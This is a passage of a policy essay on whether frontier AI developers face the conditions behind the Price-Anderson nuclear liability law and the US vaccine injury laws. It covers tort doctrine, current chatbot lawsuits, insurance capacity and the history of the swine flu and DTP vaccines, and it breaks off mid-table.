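# Whether frontier AI developers face the conditions that produced the nuclear and vaccine liability bargains

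## Liability bargains and the five conditions behind them

A liability bargain is a law that limits what an industry must pay for the harm it causes, in return for duties such as buying insurance, paying into a fund or accepting regulation. The United States has two well-known examples. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what the nuclear industry would owe after a reactor accident, and the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 required most people with injury claims to go through a compensation program before suing a vaccine maker. Both industries worked under federal regulators.

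In 2026 a similar argument began over frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. On September 15 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that these companies were asking for a liability exemption and that Congress should refuse, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He repeated the point a week later, according to Pringle (2026), *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, in Fortune.

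Bessent's description goes beyond what the companies had publicly requested. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies. That sounds more like relief from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, than from claims by injured people. FedScoop also mentions OpenAI's earlier support for an Illinois bill to limit liability for AI harms. That bill is much closer to the nuclear and vaccine precedents.

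Congress limited liability for the nuclear and vaccine industries when both were in a particular kind of trouble. Frontier AI developers may not be in that kind of trouble, and the precedents help them only if their circumstances are similar.

### The legal and insurance terms

Most American injury law is based on negligence, under which someone who injures another person by failing to take reasonable care owes damages. If a driver hits a cyclist while reading a text message, the cyclist has to prove that the driver was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. A demolition firm whose explosives crack a neighbor's wall has to pay for the damage even if it took every precaution. Parts of the law on defective products are strict in this sense, which is why much current litigation depends on whether a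 chatbot is a product.

Liability bargains use a handful of devices to change who pays, or how much. A liability cap is a legal ceiling on the total that victims can recover for one event. Federal law sets one for train accidents, covering the claims of all the passengers together. Channeling directs every claim for an accident to one party, usually the operator, so that if a supplier's faulty valve wrecks a power plant, the victims claim against the plant's owner and the valve maker owes them nothing. It is not obvious that AI developers would welcome channeling, since they might be the party at the end of the channel. Anthropic objected to something similar in a comment that NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) quotes: rules holding developers solely responsible for all potential harms, it argued, could hinder progress. (NTIA is the National Telecommunications and Information Administration,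 which advises the president on telecommunications policy.)

An indemnity is a promise to pay claims made against somebody else. A government might promise a company that builds explosives for the army that it will pay any bystanders the company injures. The bystanders can still recover their losses in full, but taxpayers bear the cost.

No-fault compensation pays injured people from a fund without proof that anyone was negligent. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes the international schemes for COVID-19 vaccines, which paid people for injuries even in countries whose courts could not have handled a lawsuit. The manufacturers could ship doses without first working out their legal exposure in every country.

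A safe harbor is legal protection that a firm gains by meeting stated conditions. For example, a website that promptly removes pirated films when the copyright owner complains can avoid paying damages for hosting them. Few NTIA commenters discussed safe harbors for AI, and some of those who did doubted that developers should have one for the harms their systems cause. Several favored protecting outside researchers who test the systems in good faith.

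Preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter, often comes up in the same debates, but it need not limit liability. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would have barred new state obligations on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). With such a clause in force, a family could presumably still sue over a death.

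Insurance capacity is the most that insurers together will put at risk on one policyholder or event. A backstop is a public promise to pay losses above what insurers and the industry can cover. A firm is judgment-proof when it owes more in damages than it has assets to pay. If a company with $10 billion in assets causes $100 billion in harm, and nobody has insured the difference, the victims bear $90 billion of the loss whatever a court decides.

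### What a frontier developer owes today

No federal statute gives frontier developers a liability bargain, and the ordinary law that applies to them is unsettled. In 2024, NTIA left the subject to courts, agencies and legislatures. Its list of open questions, most of which remain unresolved, included who in the chain from developer to user should pay and whether liability should depend on fault.

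In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan argues that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. (A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order payment.) Negligence covers any activity that poses a foreseeable risk of injury, including the careless use of a model inside the company or a failure to guard it against theft. But it imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Under existing doctrine, the customer has no negligence claim against the developer. The same reasoning might leave many businesses without a claim after a cyberattack that cost them billions but caused no injury or physical damage. If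 so, a developer's legal exposure could be much smaller than the damage its models could do, and a liability cap would have less to limit.

Whether strict product liability applies depends largely on whether courts treat software as a product. In the leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who used the company's chatbots, killed himself. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that strict product liability does not cover software because software is not a tangible good. A federal judge in Florida rejected the argument in May 2025 and let most of the suit go ahead, a ruling that Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) called the first of its kind. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers,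 describes the decision as confirming that courts are extending to AI an approach they had already used for social media.

That may be reading a lot into one trial judge's order. The judge refused to send the question to an appeals court early, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service, and states may well reach different answers.

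Meanwhile, lawsuits are accumulating. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The plaintiffs say that the company rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing and that the chatbot's flattery damaged users' mental health. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October. In Florida, victims and families have sued OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company replied that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too, according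 to Mathur-Ashton's *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026). Florida's attorney general has separately sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and opened a criminal investigation (Rinkerman, 2026).

All of these cases concern injuries to particular people. They could become expensive, but none of them establishes what a developer would owe after a disaster such as an engineered epidemic or the failure of a power grid. Congress wrote the nuclear law for losses of that size.

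Legislatures could also make the law stricter for developers. California already bars defendants from arguing that they are not responsible because the AI acted autonomously. In October 2026, a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. A company that expects stricter law has a reason to seek a bargain early.

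### Five conditions, each with a test

Accounts of the 1957 and 1986 laws commonly cite five conditions. Each is useful for assessing AI only if it has a test that an industry could fail.

**Insurers offer far less than the exposure.** This test compares the insurance available to an industry with the largest damages a court could plausibly award. An industry fails the test if it can buy cover for most of that amount. Tran reports that insurers have begun to pilot policies for losses from chatbot errors, but also that private insurance works best where harms are foreseeable and limited in size. Insurers may therefore readily cover small mistakes while offering no cover for catastrophes.

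**There is an official or accepted figure for the worst loss.** A legislature setting a liability cap needs some idea of how large the losses above it could be. An industry meets this condition only if a public body has published an estimate of the worst loss, or if the industry and its critics both use one. It fails if serious estimates differ a thousandfold. Tran argues that neither the probability nor the severity of AI risks is determinate. If that is right, the AI industry would find this condition hard to meet.

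Dollar amounts in AI bills don't necessarily estimate how bad the worst case would be. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, relaying a report by Politico, describes a proposal that would let the government block a model only to prevent a predictable disaster that was about to happen. The disaster would have to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage. Those numbers only set the point at which the government may step in.

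**Expected claims are large relative to the product's earnings.** Expected claims are the sum of each possible payout multiplied by its probability, plus the cost of defending the suits. If a product earns $5 million a year and attracts $20 million a year in expected claims, its maker has good reason to drop it. If it earns $5 billion, the maker can pay the same claims and keep selling it, so the industry doesn't meet this condition.

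However, a company cannot lose more than it has. A judgment-proof firm can ignore damages that exceed its assets, so an enormous worst case might deter a young company much less than a rich one with other businesses to protect.

**The state has committed itself to having the product.** Speeches about national greatness don't meet this condition. It requires firmer commitments, such as public money, purchase contracts or laws that require people to use the product. It also depends on whether the state needs the particular supplier, because the state loses little if one company of five leaves and the other four can serve its customers. Tran doubts that AI is a public good in the way that vaccination is, because private companies with commercial interests do most of the development. He warns that public backing could let those companies keep the profits while the public shares the losses. He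 makes an exception where the government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

**A regulator can license, inspect and stop the activity.** An industry meets this condition only if an agency has all three powers. Some proposals fall between passing and failing. The Anthropic draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge before suspending a model, while a Senate draft described by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* would give Washington a power to block unsafe ones. Ramakrishnan calls the regulation that now applies before a model's release "anemic".

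### How the conditions fit together

These conditions are connected by the exit threat, in which a firm says it will stop making a product unless the law limits its liability. The threat is credible only if the firm would be better off stopping than continuing without the limit. Without insurance, the firm would have to carry the risk itself. An accepted worst-case figure shows everyone how large that risk is, and poor earnings mean that the product isn't worth it. Without poor earnings, the threat starts to look like a bluff, because a very profitable firm may keep making the product even if it is uninsured.

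The state must also be committed to the product itself, because otherwise the legislature has no reason to respond to a credible threat to withdraw it. Companies abandon unprofitable products all the time, and Congress does nothing.

The regulator matters because limiting liability weakens one of the incentives to be careful, and something has to replace it. An agency that can inspect a plant and shut it down protects the public without relying on lawsuits after the harm is done, and it lets the state hold the industry to its side of the deal. Ramakrishnan argues that AI needs such oversight even if liability stays as it is. Fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their own models, and society currently relies on those developers to find them.

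These five conditions are an analyst's reading of the history. Congress did not work through such a list in either year, and two cases that both ended in a bargain can't show which of their common features mattered. Some of the conditions may not even hold for the original cases. Tran writes that nuclear power promised high profit margins, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that poor earnings drove the 1957 law, although he also describes private firms as reluctant to invest for a long time. Perhaps the relevant measure was a reactor's earnings in its first years compared with the rest of a utility's business.

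Industries might instead get protection because they have enough political influence, with or without a credible threat to leave, and this simpler explanation needs to be ruled out. Internet platforms and gun makers also obtained legal protection, while tobacco companies sought it from Congress in the 1990s and failed. If the five conditions explain anything, they should help account for these different outcomes.

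## Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957

Until 1954 only the US government could own a reactor or its fuel, so nobody needed to buy insurance against a reactor accident. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies build and run reactors under license from the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the government's nuclear work. It also left the companies liable for accidents, even those caused by faulty fuel leased from the government.

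Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, raised the problem with Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy while that law was still under discussion. He warned that a major accident could cost more than any contractor or insurance company owned. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1997) follows the argument through the next three years of studies and hearings.

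According to the Department of Energy (2021), Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private industry might have withdrawn from the nuclear program over liability. Testimony from those years mostly supports this account, though some details fit it less well.

### What the Act provided

The Act, the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 85-256* (1957), set up two layers of money to pay for accidents. The operator of a large reactor had to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers would sell. Above that, the government promised an indemnity of up to $500 million per accident. Total liability was capped at the sum of the two layers, which came to $560 million because insurers were offering about $60 million.

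The indemnity covered the operator and anyone else who might be liable. A farmer whose land was ruined could still sue the company that made a faulty pump, but the operator's insurance and the government would pay. This was looser than channeling, because victims could sue companies other than the operator, but it protected suppliers in much the same way. If claims seemed likely to exceed the cap, a federal court could divide the money among the victims and hold some back for illnesses that appeared later.

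Operators paid very little for the government's layer. The standard fee was $30 a year for every thousand kilowatts of heat a reactor could produce. A reactor producing 500,000 kilowatts would pay $15,000 a year for $500 million of cover, or $30 per million. Private insurers charged a power reactor at least $1,000 per million. The government's layer should have been cheaper, because an accident was less likely to reach it, but a price 33 times lower looks like a subsidy. The Commission had wanted to charge a nominal $100 for administration, but the fee was introduced after the Bureau of the Budget objected that free protection would be a subsidy.

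### A shortage of insurance, not a refusal

People sometimes say that insurers refused to cover nuclear power. In fact they offered it more than they had ever offered any other industry.

In 1955 the Commission gave ten insurance executives security clearances so they could study its data and visit its plants. They reported that a catastrophe was unlikely but potentially more serious than anything then known in industry. That October they thought they could offer $25 million of liability cover per plant. By May 1956 insurers had organized three pools, and Mazuzan puts the total available at $60 million to $65 million for each installation. The previous record for any industry was $15 million.

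An insurance pool divides a risk into shares small enough that each company could survive losing its share. The minimum share in the two largest pools was $25,000. American Nuclear Insurers, the successor to one of them, still spreads risk this way. In 1956 even several of the biggest insurers together could not have supplied the coverage the nuclear industry wanted, so the coverage limit depended on how many companies joined and how much each would risk.

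The prices also suggest that insurers had run short of capacity. In early 1957 the pools quoted $250,000 a year for Dresden, a plant that General Electric was building near Chicago for the utility Commonwealth Edison. They charged the most for the first million dollars of cover, and each million above $40 million cost only 2.5 percent as much as the first. Insurers evidently thought a loss that large was improbable, yet they offered no more than about $60 million of cover. They told Congress that they regarded anything bigger as the government's problem.

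This was probably enough for most accidents. According to an outline of the cover from the period, in an archive kept by the human rights group ICAAD, $60 million should pay for all but the most serious ones. The story that insurers flatly refused to cover reactors may come partly from Chet Holifield, a California congressman and the bill's main opponent, who cited their refusal to write *full* coverage as evidence that reactors were dangerous. His point was reasonable, but the word "full" is easily dropped when people repeat it.

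### How WASH-740 estimated the worst accident

The $500 million indemnity was based on almost no analysis. James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, suggested the figure in 1956 because it was halfway between zero and $1 billion. Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance executive who chaired the committee, accepted it. He thought colleagues worried about the budget would reject an unlimited indemnity. The Commission wanted no limit because it could find no sound basis for any particular one.

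In May 1956 Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, undercut his own agency by telling the committee that the worst accident at a reactor producing 100,000 kilowatts of heat would do between $50 million and $200 million in property damage. Anderson asked why, in that case, $500 million wasn't enough. A month later the Commission sent higher estimates, up to $900 million for a plant that generated 200,000 kilowatts of electricity, but the committee kept the $500 million figure.

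Anderson asked for a fuller study that July, and Brookhaven National Laboratory carried it out. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, better known as WASH-740, was ready in March 1957, days before the next hearings.

The study considered a typical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, beside a large body of water and about 30 miles from a major city. It assumed that the reactor had run for 180 days, long enough for radioactive material to build up in the fuel, and examined three accidents. In the first, the material escaped from the core but stayed inside the containment building. In the second, the gases, the iodine and 1 percent of the strontium escaped from the building. In the third, half of all the radioactive material escaped into the air.

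For the two accidents that breached the building, the authors calculated where the material would go by day and night, in dry weather and rain, and for two particle sizes. They estimated how many people would receive dangerous doses and how much property would be contaminated. For the third accident, Mazuzan gives ranges of zero to 3,400 deaths, zero to 43,000 injuries, and $500,000 to about $7 billion in property damage.

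The three figures are therefore the top ends of separate ranges. They don't necessarily describe one event, because the weather that exposes the most people may not contaminate the most land. The study used pessimistic values where there was uncertainty, but it said that sufficiently bad conditions could cause even greater damage than these figures.

The following table compares the highest estimates of property damage with the money available. The percentages are simple division.

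| Estimate | Reactor | Highest property damage | Share covered by $60 million | Share covered by $560 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libby, May 1956 | 100,000 kW of heat | $200 million | 30% | All |
| Commission's letter, June 1956 | 200,000 kW of electricity | $900 million | 7% | 62% |
| WASH-740, March 1957 | 500,000 kW of heat | $7 billion | 0.9% | 8% |

Under the last estimate, $6.4 billion of property damage would have had no guaranteed source of payment. The actual shortfall would have been larger, because the same $560 million also had to compensate the injured and the families of the dead.

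WASH-740 was much more tentative about how likely any of this was. It considered three ways to estimate the likelihood, but two of them lacked adequate data. Operating experience was no use because too few reactors had run for too short a time, and a good early record might not last as plants aged. The second method was to combine the chances of each component failing, but nobody had reliable numbers for the components. For example, the effects of years of radiation on reactor materials were largely unknown.

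WASH-740 relied on expert opinion to estimate the chance of a major reactor accident. Some experts thought that such a calculation was impossible in principle, and others feared that any number would make their knowledge look firmer than it was. The few who gave estimates put the yearly chance of a major release outside the containment building at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion for each reactor. WASH-740 warned that these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact", but used the most pessimistic one as an illustration. With a hundred reactors and 3,000 deaths in each accident, an American's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident would be one in 50 million, compared with one in 5,000 for a car accident.

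The industry had an official worst-case figure by the time Congress voted, so the second condition was met. The figure mattered mainly as evidence that a loss could far exceed what insurers would pay. Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, used the study behind the figure to press for the law, while Holifield, who argued against the bill, said it showed that the government was taking on a potential liability of several billion dollars. The figure didn't determine the cap, which Congress left where Ramey had put it.

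### Companies with little to lose by stopping

Nobody was yet making commercial profits from nuclear power in 1957, and the high profit margins that Tran describes were still only a hope. The country's first large nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, didn't start up until December. According to minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission, Charles Weaver of Westinghouse said that large companies in the civilian program had lost money because their engineering estimates were wrong.

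The companies' position hardened as the bill took shape. In 1955 Hudson Searing, president of the New York utility Consolidated Edison, testified that his company was large enough to go ahead without a government program. By March 1956 he said it would build its reactor but not fuel it until someone solved the insurance problem. Other utilities said they wouldn't even begin construction. A Westinghouse vice president testified that the company would not build even a test reactor without protection, according to the Multinational Monitor (1986), a magazine critical of the industry.

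General Electric made the most specific threat. In March 1957 McCune told the Joint Committee that work on Dresden would stop if the bill failed. All his company's civilian nuclear contracts had clauses that allowed this, and he didn't see how any other supplier could reach a different conclusion.

General Electric and Westinghouse's threat to leave the nuclear business unless their liability was capped looks credible. Both had large businesses in other electrical equipment, and a utility that wanted more power could build a coal plant. A reactor brought in no profit and exposed their other businesses to claims, so the companies would probably have been better off stopping than operating without a cap.

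However, the *expected* claims were not obviously large. If a $7 billion accident had a yearly chance of one in 100,000, it would add $70,000 a year to the expected cost of running a reactor. At one in a billion, it would add $7. Even the higher figure is well below what insurers wanted for Dresden's ordinary cover. These sums leave out injuries and smaller accidents, and the probabilities were guesses, but the companies still seem to have feared ruin more than the expected cost. A firm can reasonably refuse a small chance of losing everything when it has almost nothing to gain. The earnings condition therefore fits 1957 only if it includes what else the company could lose.

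There is also some evidence that the companies could wait. In January 1956 a panel appointed by the Joint Committee found that, for at least two or three years, a lack of insurance wouldn't delay any substantial private activity. When the bill failed to reach a vote that summer, industry representatives assured Strauss that their reactor programs would continue. Strauss later told Republican leaders that the companies were still investing because they were confident the bill would pass.

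This means that nobody tested the threat, but not that it was a bluff. The danger to the public begins when fuel goes into the reactor, so a company could keep building for years and decide at the end. Minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission show that its staff drafted the Commission's own bill on the assumption that companies needed more protection than private insurers could give. Congress acted on much the same assumption before Dresden was finished.

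### A government that wanted private reactors

President Eisenhower committed the United States to civilian nuclear power in his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations in 1953, which proposed sharing the technology with other countries. In February 1956 he approved the release of 40,000 kilograms of nuclear material for reactors at home and abroad, according to the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission also gave financial help to companies that built demonstration plants.

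But the government didn't strictly need those companies. A bill sponsored by Holifield and Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee would have ordered the Commission to build and operate several kinds of reactor itself. Its supporters believed the country was falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. Gore called the competition a race in which anything but victory would be a disastrous defeat. The Senate passed the bill in July 1956 by 49 votes to 40. The House sent it back to committee by 203 to 191, with Democrats from coal states joining Republicans. Eisenhower said he would have vetoed it.

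In response, the Democrats let the indemnity bill die for that session. They had considered the two proposals parts of one program, and after losing the public half, they saw little reason to help the companies.

So the companies' bargaining power depended partly on a political choice, the administration's decision to rule out public construction. With public construction, the government could have carried the risk as it had before 1954, and a threat from General Electric would have mattered less, though the Commission would probably still have needed contractors to design and build the plants. Without it, the government could get reactors only through private companies. If McCune was right that his competitors would also stop, the government couldn't turn to another supplier willing to take the risk.

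### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

Reactor operators already had a federal regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, which could refuse a license or stop a plant. But Congress had also told the Commission to help the industry grow. A Columbia University study, prepared for an industry group in 1956, described the Commission as a "sponsor, participant, regulator, guardian and mediator."

The conflict became public that summer. The Power Reactor Development Company, a group led by the utility Detroit Edison, wanted to build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, 29 miles from Detroit. The Commission's outside safety advisers had warned that no experiment had confirmed the company's safety assumptions. A small government reactor of a related type had partly melted during a test in November 1955. The Commission approved construction anyway, then argued internally about whether to show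 Congress the advisers' reports.

Insurers also had an interest in a strict regulator. The executives who studied reactors in 1955 wanted the advisory committee to continue and said stringent safety standards were necessary for licensing. But detailed standards didn't exist yet. Rogers McCullough, the committee's chairman, told Congress that reactor safety depended on careful design, skillful operation, adequate maintenance and "a good deal of luck".

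Anderson used the companies' need for the indemnity to get reforms that the Commission had resisted. His additions to the bill made the safety advisers a permanent committee established by law, required them to publish a report on every power reactor, and required the Commission to hold a public hearing on each license application. The Commission disliked these provisions but accepted them because it wanted the rest of the law. Holifield proposed going further and barring a license whenever the advisers objected, but the House overwhelmingly rejected his amendment.

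Holifield also worried that companies protected from large claims would take greater risks, especially by building near cities. He wanted the government to put reactors on isolated sites until it knew more. The 1957 Act left siting decisions with the Commission. The fifth condition was only partly met, because the public gave up part of its right to compensation in exchange for oversight by an agency that was also promoting the industry.

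### How the scheme changed after 1957

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety the following year, but not the job of promoting nuclear power.

In 1975 the liability cap was still $560 million. The government had reduced its share as insurers offered more, and private insurance now supplied $125 million and the government $435 million, according to a White House memorandum in the Ford Presidential Library. By then the law also provided for no-fault liability and payments to victims immediately after an accident.

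The 1975 amendments began to move the upper layer of coverage from taxpayers to the industry through retrospective premiums, which some proposals for AI copy. Reactor owners pay nothing into this layer in advance, but if an accident anywhere in the country costs more than the private insurance will cover, every owner has to contribute. Each company thus has a financial interest in the safety of its competitors' plants, and the money available grows with the number of reactors.

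The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025, describes the current layers of coverage. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance, at an average premium of about $1.5 million a year. If damages exceeded that amount, owners would pay up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15 billion together. A court could raise those payments by 5 percent, which would bring total coverage to a little over $16 billion. If that ran out, Congress would have to consider whether more relief was needed.

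The largest payout so far followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the private cover then available, so the payout never reached the upper layer of cover.

Consumer prices have risen more than elevenfold since 1957. WASH-740's $7 billion estimate would be about $80 billion today, and the current $16 billion would cover about a fifth of it, compared with 8 percent under the original Act. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the owners' promises to one another. The insurers' original $60 million would be almost $700 million today, so their current $500 million is a smaller commitment than the one they made before any of these plants had opened.

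In the 1950s, insurance executives expected insurance capacity to increase as they learned more about reactors, and the original indemnity was available only for licenses issued before August 1967. Twenty years later, Congress's auditor, the GAO, testified that full private insurance was still unavailable and that the industry was still unwilling to accept the risk without protection. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065.

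## Vaccines: the swine flu law of 1976 and the childhood vaccine law of 1986

In 1976 and 1986, Congress passed laws to protect vaccine makers from lawsuits. The 1976 law covered only the swine flu vaccine given in an emergency program, and it made the federal government the defendant. The 1986 law covers routine childhood vaccines and is still in force. Vaccine makers feared thousands of separate injury claims, whereas the Price-Anderson Act addressed the risk of a single enormous nuclear accident.

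### The swine flu vaccine that stayed in vats

In January 1976 a flu virus that appeared identical to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic broke out at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one person. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The government asked four companies for 200 million doses and assumed they would charge little more than cost.

Officials at the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) were already worried about liability. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg 1978), a study written for the next health secretary, reports that Bruce Dull, an assistant director of the CDC, warned in a January 5 memo that liability might drive vaccine makers out of business. The worry came from a 1974 case, *Reyes v. Wyeth*, in which an appeals court upheld a $200,000 award to a baby who developed polio after receiving Wyeth's vaccine at a Texas clinic.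 Wyeth had packed a printed warning with the vaccine, and experts testified that the vaccine hadn't caused the illness. The court still held that Wyeth should have warned the family or made sure that the state did, which seems hard for a company to do at every clinic in the country.

Insurers worried more about the number of claims than about large awards, according to Neustadt and Fineberg's chapter *Liability*. Their policies obliged them to defend the vaccine makers in court, however weak the case. With 200 million doses, if one person in a thousand had filed a claim and each claim had cost $1,000 to answer, the defense would have cost $200 million before any awards were paid. Insurers had no experience to help them estimate the claim rate or the cost per claim. On June 25 their trade association told officials that the makers' existing cover would end in five days and that no insurer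 would replace it.

The manufacturers refused to bear the risk themselves. They kept producing vaccine but wouldn't bottle it, and by late July about 100 million doses were in vats, weeks away from use. Officials had assumed that the companies could hardly stop in the middle of a national program. In May, officials had considered going ahead without Merrell, the firm pressing hardest for protection, but Merrell was due to supply a quarter of the vaccine.

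Under pressure from televised hearings, insurers put together a plan in July. American companies would cover the first $12.5 million of each maker's losses, at a high price, but no one in the United States or abroad would cover losses above that. On July 30 the insurers withdrew. In 1957, by contrast, insurers had offered reactor owners a record amount of cover, so the first condition was much more clearly present for swine flu than for nuclear power.

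The companies also had little to gain by going ahead, since they were working roughly at cost. The law Congress eventually passed required them to give up any profit on the swine flu vaccine. Their threat to stop was therefore credible, and they had already partly carried it out.

Even so, Congress nearly let the program fail. By late July, no one anywhere had caught swine flu in six months. Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, had asked at a hearing whether insurers were using the possible pandemic "to blackmail the American people into paying higher insurance rates". Then, on August 1, newspapers began to report a deadly respiratory disease among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania.

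For four days swine flu seemed a possible cause. The CDC ruled it out on August 5, but by then the bill was already moving through Congress. Both chambers passed it on August 10, and House members voted without copies of the text, according to the chapter *Legislation*. Ford signed it two days later. Fear of an epidemic explains why Congress suddenly acted better than the insurers' refusal or the makers' finances, which hadn't changed since July. Even when a state is committed to a product, a threat to withdraw it may not have much effect until the need feels urgent.

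### The government as defendant

Under *Public Law 94-380* (1976), anyone injured by the swine flu vaccine had to claim against the United States instead of suing the manufacturer, the clinic that gave free shots or the nurse. State law still determined liability, including strict liability where a state had it, and there was no cap on what victims could recover. If a manufacturer had been negligent, the government could sue it to get the money back. This was close to an indemnity, except that the government also defended the claims. Insurers agreed to cover the manufacturers for their remaining liability for negligence, and kept $8.5 million in premiums.

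The program vaccinated more than 45 million people between October and mid-December, but the epidemic never came. Doctors reported Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and occasionally death, in people who had received the shot. Officials suspended the program on December 16. Early estimates put the risk at about one case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, and a later study put it at half that.

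The government then made these claims much easier to win. In June 1978 Health Secretary Joseph Califano announced that people with Guillain-Barré wouldn't have to prove negligence if the vaccine had caused it. In practice the Justice Department accepted liability whenever the illness began within ten weeks of the shot. By December 1983 the government had paid more than $73 million, according to the National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985), the report of an Institute of Medicine committee. The government won nearly all the cases it contested, and the committee found only six exceptions among about 1,600 cases.

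That comes to less than $2 for each person vaccinated, which a company could presumably have added to the price. But the insurers' July plan would have provided at most $50 million for the four makers together. If all 200 million doses had been used and had led to claims at the same rate, the total would have been about $325 million. The insurers' refusal to go above $12.5 million per maker therefore looks reasonable in hindsight.

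This comparison is rough. Private companies might have fought claims that the government conceded, and they would have faced juries, while judges alone decided the swine flu cases. A company could also have lost for reasons outside its control. In *Petty v. United States*, a man became seriously ill eight days after his shot. An appeals court found the government's consent form inadequate because it warned of "severe or potentially fatal reactions" without naming his condition. The court added that Iowa law would have made Merrell strictly liable if Congress hadn't stepped in.

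Congress described the 1976 law as a stopgap until it found a permanent approach, which took another ten years. In 1977 makers of childhood vaccines and their insurers accepted a more modest solution in which states agreed by contract to warn families themselves. This kept the vaccines available for a while.

### The lawsuits over DTP

The DTP vaccine protects against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). The version then in use contained whole killed pertussis bacteria, and many parents blamed it for disabilities and developmental delays in their children. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court counted nine suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s.

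The companies' own figures suggest that litigation grew more slowly at first. In the spring of 1984, the four vaccine makers that answered the committee's survey had 166 suits pending, and about 65 more arrived over the following year. Either the number of new suits tripled soon afterward, or the survey missed many because it relied on what companies were willing to share.

Over the previous decade, the four makers had spent only $2 million on settlements and about $1.8 million on legal defense. But plaintiffs were now demanding several million dollars per case. At $3 million each, the 166 pending suits would total about $500 million.

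Two verdicts against Lederle Laboratories in 1984 made the larger number seem more plausible. In April an Idaho jury awarded $1.1 million to a child with an inflamed spinal cord. The plaintiff argued that Lederle could have sold a safer pertussis vaccine, like the one Eli Lilly had sold until 1975. However, advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had questioned whether that vaccine worked, and Wyeth, which bought the rights, never obtained a license to make it. In June a Kansas jury awarded $10 million, including $8 million in punitive damages, to a parent who caught polio after a child's vaccination.

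Both verdicts were under appeal when the committee reported. The committee worried that juries could in effect regulate the country's vaccines, because a few very large awards could end production even if most juries sided with the company.

According to the Supreme Court, Lederle estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales, presumably meaning sales of DTP vaccine, since Lederle sold other products too. The figure seems to be the total that plaintiffs were demanding, so it is a poor guide to what Lederle expected to pay. Still, if the company had to pay 1 percent of the demands, it would owe two years' sales.

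This ratio was the nearest thing to a worst-case figure, and it came from a company that wanted protection. Vaccines had no equivalent of WASH-740, the official study of reactor accidents, and it isn't obvious what such a study would have estimated. The exposure came from many separate claims, which could keep arriving for decades. In many states the deadline for suing didn't start to run until a child grew up, so the family of an injured one-year-old might have more than 20 years to sue. Congress acted in 1986 even though the second condition was missing.

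### A twentyfold rise in price

A witness for Lederle told a congressional hearing in the mid-1980s that liability represented "say 30-40% of the sales" of the company's DTP vaccine, according to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet. A dose cost Lederle 20 cents to make and sold for $2.80. Waxman, who was questioning the witness, said the price had risen 700 percent in one year and 2,000 percent in two.

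Taken literally, those percentages mean that a dose had sold for about 13 cents two years earlier and 35 cents the year after that. The table below breaks down the later price using the witness's figures.

| Part of the $2.80 price | Amount per dose |
|---|---|
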